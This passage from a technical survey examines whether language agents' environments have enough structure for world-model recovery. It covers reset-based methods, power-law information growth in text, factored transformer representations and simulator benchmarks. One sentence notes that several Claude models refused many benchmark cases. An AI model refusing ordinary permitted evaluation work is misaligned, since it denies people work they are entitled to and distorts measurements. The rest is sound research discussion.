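An agent may not need to know the hidden states to achieve goals about observations, such as getting a reply that contains the word "approved". If every hidden state produces the same observation, an agent can be optimal at all such goals while knowing nothing about how the hidden states change. Cifuentes leaves open which hidden transitions an observer can recover from goals about observations.

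### Resets

Goyal and Yadav model the observations instead of the hidden states. They assume that the environment can be reset and that the agent is optimal on a sufficiently rich class of goals. After each reset, the same actions may produce the same observations again, so a history can recur, which is impossible within one growing text. Resetting therefore restores the repeated attempts that the original proof requires, without any list of features.

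Repeating a history exactly can take many resets. If a history contains ten replies and each has a 1 in 5 chance of coming back with the same wording, it takes about 9.8 million resets on average to get all ten. Goyal and Yadav show that it is enough to reach any history that leaves nearly the same belief state, meaning nearly the same probabilities for the hidden states. This adds a small, bounded error and reduces the number of samples exponentially. For example, if four out of five wordings of each reply are equally informative, getting ten suitable replies takes about nine resets on average.

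The belief state serves the same purpose here as a feature that predicts its own next value, since it groups histories with nearly the same future. Accepting a wider range of belief states makes repeats easier but predictions less exact.

Resets are realistic for the file fields, because an engineer can restore a folder from a backup, but not for a colleague, who can't be made to forget an email. A test could replace the colleague with a language model and restart it from the same prompt, but the recovered world model would then describe the simulated colleague rather than a real one.

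Nayebi's bets against lotteries with known chances don't require the environment to return to an earlier text, because the observer can save the text and rerun the agent on it for each lottery. The guarantee averages over many different histories, so no history has to occur twice. Nayebi therefore considers the method suitable for agents in open-ended settings.

However, this gives a separate set of probabilities for each text rather than a compact model of how the environment works. Testing 120 fields after each of 1,000 texts gives 120,000 probabilities, none of which applies to the next text unless some structure connects them. Core tests, whose probabilities determine those of all other tests, would provide that structure. Nayebi suggests that they can exist in restricted deployments with resets and a finite workflow.

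## Evidence on how much structure language environments have

A factored bound is useful for language agents only if their environments have the structure it assumes. Researchers have looked for structure in text, inside trained networks and in simulated software, but these studies measure different things. An environment can be factored even if no model represents it that way. A model can also represent factors separately and still predict badly, or predict well without a coherent representation of its environment.

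### Hidden rules in text

The most encouraging results are about how much text a learner needs. A learner that treats every possible context as a separate case needs a table that grows exponentially with context length. If a few hidden rules generate the text, a learner can manage with far less text.

In the random hierarchy model, an artificial language, a hidden symbol expands into a short string of lower-level symbols, each of these expands in turn, and the bottom level is the visible text. Suppose each level has ten symbols, each symbol can expand into any of four pairs, and no two symbols share a pair. With five levels of expansion, 200 rules generate about 4.6 × 10^19 texts of 32 characters. Another level doubles the length of the texts and adds only 40 rules.

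*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) explains that a learner that has worked out the hidden symbols needs fewer examples because it doesn't have to memorize every combination of characters below them. The number of examples a deep network needs then grows polynomially with text length instead of exponentially. Rare rules take longer to learn. If a symbol has ten expansions whose frequencies fall with the square of their rank, the rarest takes 100 times as many examples as the most common.

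Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, extended this work to real text. They found that the correlation between two tokens falls with the distance L between them as L^(−c), with c = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and c = 0.94 for a set of Wikipedia articles. A learner can detect a correlation only if it exceeds the sampling noise, which shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of training text. The text needed to use tokens at distance L therefore grows as L^(2c). A context ten times as long needs about 58 times as much text for the stories and 76 times as much for the articles.

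The researchers also measured how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows, and found exponents of 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for the articles. Dividing each by 2c predicts how fast a model's avoidable error should fall with more training data, giving exponents of 0.185 and 0.141. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and networks the researchers trained from scratch improved at rates consistent with both predictions.

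Even with the largest training sets in these experiments, the networks could use only a few tens of tokens of context, or a few sentences. The correlations in the Wikipedia articles start to fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. The formula uses measured correlations and uncertainty without assuming a hidden hierarchy, so its success is consistent with text having one but doesn't establish it.

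### Information that keeps accumulating

A fixed list of variables limits how much the past can reveal about the future. Suppose 20 on/off switches generate a text by known rules. The earlier text helps predict the later text only through the present switch settings, so the two share at most 20 bits of information. If the reader also has to learn the 800 probabilities in those rules from the text, the shared information keeps growing, but only logarithmically, by at most about 400 bits each time the text doubles in length.

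In 1990 Hilberg reinterpreted Claude Shannon's experiments on human readers, which used strings of up to about 100 letters. He suggested what became Hilberg's hypothesis, that in natural language the information shared by two adjacent blocks of text grows as a power of their length. Early tests relied on compression programs, which can mislead. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) notes that one standard compression method gives roughly power-law growth even for sources with a fixed number of parameters, although another method distinguishes these from sources with true power-law growth.

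Language models now provide better estimates. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that in many texts, uncertainty about the next character was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context. *L²M* (2025) found that the information shared by adjacent segments grows as a power of their length.

*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports the longest measurements, using 500 historical books and 500 long scientific documents, each cut to at most 131,008 tokens. Four language models each scored a passage twice, with and without the preceding passage as context. The difference is the number of bits the earlier passage saves in predicting the later one.

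The saving grew as a power of passage length over a range of about a thousandfold, with exponents of 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents. Doubling the length multiplied the saving by about one and a half. Lufkin and colleagues found no plateau, and the same pattern held when the earlier and later passages had different lengths.

This is strong evidence against a short fixed list of variables, but it doesn't rule out a long one. A source with enough variables could follow the same curve up to the longest passage tested and level off later. The saving also depends on the language models and may not equal the true shared information. Estimates of the exponent still differ between methods. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) reports that a widely used compression method gives about 0.8.

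The number of variables can grow while each one stays simple. Dębowski describes an artificial source, the Santa Fe process, in which an endless series of coin tosses fixes the answers to an endless list of yes-or-no questions. Each statement in the text answers one question chosen at random, and some questions are chosen much more often than others. The first statement about a question provides one new bit, and later ones repeat it. If the questions' frequencies are set suitably, a text ten times as long covers about four times as many questions, and shared information grows as text length to the power 0.6.

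This source is about as factored as a process can be, even though no fixed list of variables describes it. Each answer depends only on its own previous value and never changes, so one shared rule covers them all. Because that rule is deterministic, the answers add nothing to the goal depth that recovery requires. Power-law growth is therefore a problem for a bound that has a separate table for each of a fixed number of variables, but not for a bound that counts shared rules.

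Real text probably has more structure than a collection of independent facts. In the Santa Fe process, the order of earlier statements doesn't affect what they reveal. Lufkin and colleagues shuffled the earlier passage in chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens, leaving the chunk nearest the predicted text in place. The earlier passage helped prediction less after shuffling, and the drop was smallest for the largest chunks. Some of the drop may have occurred because shuffling cuts sentences in two and the models were trained on unshuffled text.

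*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on randomly generated grammars. It assumes that distant context helps mainly because the reader is still working out which grammar produced the text. The reader would then be accumulating knowledge of fixed rules, not a growing list of changing variables. This account fits the data about equally well over a wide range of constants, so the fit is weak evidence for it.

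Source code shows a different pattern from prose. In 228 Python and Rust repositories, Lufkin and colleagues found that the gain from each doubling of context stayed flat up to about a kilobyte before declining. In 56 projects written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the gain peaked at a few hundred bytes. A single power law fits neither pattern. But these measurements are of program text. An agent that uses software acts on its files and fields, which may be much simpler or much more complicated than the code.

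### Factors inside a network

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a network separates factors that are unlabeled in its training data. They ran five small random processes side by side and gave each combination of outputs an arbitrary number from 0 to 431. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only on sequences of these numbers, and it learned to predict the next one.

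To predict well, the network has to track what the sequence reveals about the five hidden processes. Each process has three hidden states, so two numbers are enough to describe an observer's beliefs about it. Tracking the five processes separately takes 10 dimensions, whereas tracking every combination of their states takes 3^5 − 1 = 242.

The researchers counted how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's internal activity. Tracking the five processes separately should take 10 dimensions, and tracking them jointly should take 135. During training, the count fell from about 100 and settled at 11. The network also stored the five processes in nearly perpendicular directions. A wider network with room for the full joint representation behaved similarly.

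In theory the saving grows quickly with the number of processes, since ten such processes need 20 dimensions if represented separately and 59,048 if represented jointly. The experiments all used five processes, so they confirm the prediction only at that size.

Shai and colleagues also arranged the processes in a chain, so that each depended on the outputs of those before it. The network still separated the processes as long as the observed tokens were enough to keep beliefs about them independent.

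They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and a random token is misleading about all five processes at once, so uncertainty about one process becomes linked to uncertainty about the others. Tracking each process separately therefore loses information. With 20% of tokens replaced, the network still stayed close to ten dimensions. With more noise, it still dropped to about ten within a few hundred training steps and only later expanded, which improved its predictions.

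This preference makes factors inside a network poor evidence of factors in the world. The network adopted a factored form even where doing so discarded useful information, so a language model might do the same with an environment that doesn't factor. The reverse inference can also fail. In the noise experiment, the five hidden processes remained independent, but the best beliefs about them did not separate. Shai and colleagues didn't test a process with no useful factors, and their networks predicted sequences but took no actions.

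### What one action changes

Tests of language models as simulators are closer to the recovery problem, because the model has to predict the effect of an action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that off-the-shelf models were unreliable at simulating text games. Training has since helped, but performance still differs greatly between actions that change something and actions that don't.

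*RLVR-World* (2025) trained a model on state transitions from 31 text games and tested it on 2,954 of them. The model predicted the next state correctly in 73.6% of cases where nothing changed and 33.1% where something did, or 57.0% overall. Given these scores, nothing changed in about 59% of the cases, so a program that always predicted "no change" would have scored about 59%, slightly more than the trained model.

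Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, counted how many fields each action changes. Their environments are small programs, such as a fund manager's records or a login system. A model receives the complete current state, the action and the code that carries it out, so it doesn't have to remember or guess anything. It must predict the environment's reply and the new state. When no field changed, seven models from early 2026 predicted the new state correctly at least 99% of the time. The table shows the models' results when fields did change, with 100 cases per row.

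| Fields changed | Cases with the whole new state correct, worst to best model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |

Some decline is unavoidable when every field must be right. If the best model had an independent 81% chance of getting each of five fields right, it would get all five right 35% of the time. No model exceeded 6%, so the fields in larger changes must be harder, or errors in them must not be independent.

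Part of the difficulty comes from unpredictable values. In about a quarter of the cases where an action changed at least three fields and a model got the state wrong, the correct answer contained a clock time or another value generated at run time. Models also tended to omit side effects. When the correct answer included a newly created item, such as a log entry, 68–79% of their failures left out new items.

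The number of fields matters less when one rule covers them all. One action in the benchmark blocks ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, which changes ten fields, and all six models predicted the result correctly. Returning a piece of equipment changes only five fields, but these follow different rules, and every model failed. Liu and colleagues give this difference as the reason accuracy recovers at seven changes. The results suggest that the number of distinct rules measures difficulty better than the number of fields, as the idea of shared rules would predict.

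The researchers chose the benchmark's cases to cover every count of changed fields from 0 to 12, so the benchmark doesn't show how often real actions change many fields. A training set they built to resemble their source environments gives a rough idea. In 2,000 of its 4,230 examples with a state change, only one or two fields change. Apart from run-time values, the state and action fully determine the changes, so even an action that changes 12 fields need not require deep goals.

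*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur et al., 2026) made the task harder by hiding the state. Models see only the earlier actions and replies, sometimes more than a thousand turns, and must predict the reply to one more action. The benchmark has 1,632 cases from programming, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.6%, and no other model scored above 30%.

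| What the action changes | Average success of 20 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.5% |
| One object that it names | 27.1% |
| Two or more objects that it names | 27.5% |
| At least one object that it doesn't name | 5.1% |

Changing several named objects was no harder than changing one. Scores dropped sharply when effects spread to objects that the action didn't mention, where a model has to know how variables depend on one another. But almost all of these cases are long artificial audits, where the answer contains many values and a single error counts as failure, so Saban and colleagues warn against concluding that the spread itself causes the errors. Refusals also count as failures in the averages, and four Claude models refused many cases.

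In one of the audits, models must decide which requests to change a resource are valid under voting rules stated 720 turns earlier. The rules depend on a number that changes 49 times and never appears in the text. GPT-6 Astra correctly worked out that it was 89. Grok 4.6 got 262, then applied every rule correctly to the wrong number. In the 22 cases the researchers read closely, models differed mostly in how well they tracked such hidden values, not in how well they applied the rules.

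Neither benchmark measures how many parents each field has, although researchers could obtain that number from the code behind the environments.

Low scores also don't show that an agent lacks the knowledge a recovery procedure would look for. An agent might be good at choosing the more feasible of two goals even if it is bad at writing out a complete new state.

### World models made of small programs

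If an environment consists of many simple rules, a learner should be able to find them one at a time. *PoE-World* (2025) does this for Atari video games. Earlier systems searched for one large program to describe a whole game, and they worked poorly beyond simple grid worlds. PoE-World instead writes many small programs, each covering part of the game's behavior, and multiplies their predictions. From a brief demonstration, it built models good enough to plan with in complex games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is known for requiring long sequences of steps.

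A product of programs is looser than a factored process, because several programs can make predictions about the same object. Still, PoE-World's success on so little data is good evidence that these Atari games have compact rules, which is to be expected because people wrote them as programs. The result shows that a learner can find such rules where they exist, but it gives little reason to expect them in a conversation.

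### Correct answers from a wrong model

A model can do well at its usual task without having learned the environment's structure. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested this in settings with a finite list of states and fixed transitions, the kind of environment that the flat recovery theorems describe. One model gave good directions for taxi rides, but its implied map was incoherent. A nonexistent street in such a map would go unnoticed as long as the usual routes avoided it, but the model's directions became unreliable when there were detours.

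The taxi result is consistent with the recovery theorems, which assume much more than good next-step prediction on familiar data. Reaching a destination while avoiding certain streets is also a goal, and an agent competent at all such goals would need a correct map. The taxi model was competent only on ordinary trips.

Looking inside the model may not settle the matter either. Researchers often use a probe, a simple program trained to read a variable, such as the position of a chess piece, from a network's internal activity. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can wrongly suggest that a world model is sound. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes instead testing how a model generalizes, by repeatedly fitting it to small artificial datasets consistent with a proposed world model and checking whether what it learns respects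 that world model's states. For example, a network that has learned Newton's mechanics from planetary orbits should tend to learn functions that obey Newton's laws.

Simulated software has a similar problem. In the original tests by Liu and colleagues, when five fields changed, GLM-5 gave exactly the right reply 90% of the time but the right state only 2% of the time. An agent in that simulation would usually read that its action had succeeded, as it would in the real program, and discover the error only when a later action depended on the missing change. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) adds that an agent may make a different decision from predicted text even when it closely matches the real text. Both findings are reasons to test a recovered model on long sequences of actions, where an undetected error can affect later actions.

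### Software and open conversation

The evidence that language environments have enough structure is strongest for software, where a single rule often accounts for many changes. These rules also seem to carry over between programs. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 examples, none of them from the benchmark's environments. It predicted 45.3% of states correctly, compared with 42.3% for the best of the much larger general models. The difference could be chance, since there were only 400 test cases. But if a small model does as well as large ones on programs it has never seen, it has probably learned something general about how such programs behave.

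Software still has hidden variables. *From Word to World* (2025) points out that the true state of a text environment is richer than the description the agent receives. The voting audit is an extreme example, since its outcome depends on a number the text never shows. Unlike a colleague's beliefs, that number exists in the program, so an engineer can look it up and add it to the list of variables.

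The most hopeful argument for open conversation is that the growing information in text might be mostly simple facts, as in the Santa Fe process. Names, dates and earlier promises may accumulate without limit while all following the same rule, that they don't change. But shuffling earlier text makes it less useful, which suggests that the arrangement of facts matters too. The growth measurements also come from books and scientific papers, not from dialogue in which each speaker responds to the other.

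The interactive tests include little open conversation. The 193 dialogue cases in GlobeBench have answers that the researchers can compute by running a program, such as the result of a customer's request. Average success on these cases was 11.8%, compared with 27.8% for games, but Saban and colleagues attribute most of the differences between domains to how many of the hard audits each contains. No program can compute how a real colleague would react to a tactless message, so a model's prediction of that reaction cannot be scored in the same way.

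Even in software, these studies are far too coarse to show that a factorization is accurate enough. On the panel of 20 switches, overlooked influences had to be no larger than about 0.001. Measuring one probability near one half with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 250,000 observations under the same conditions. An engineer can avoid this work by reading a program's source code to see which fields affect which. Neither method works for a colleague's replies, because there is no source code and the colleague can react to a given draft for the first time only once.
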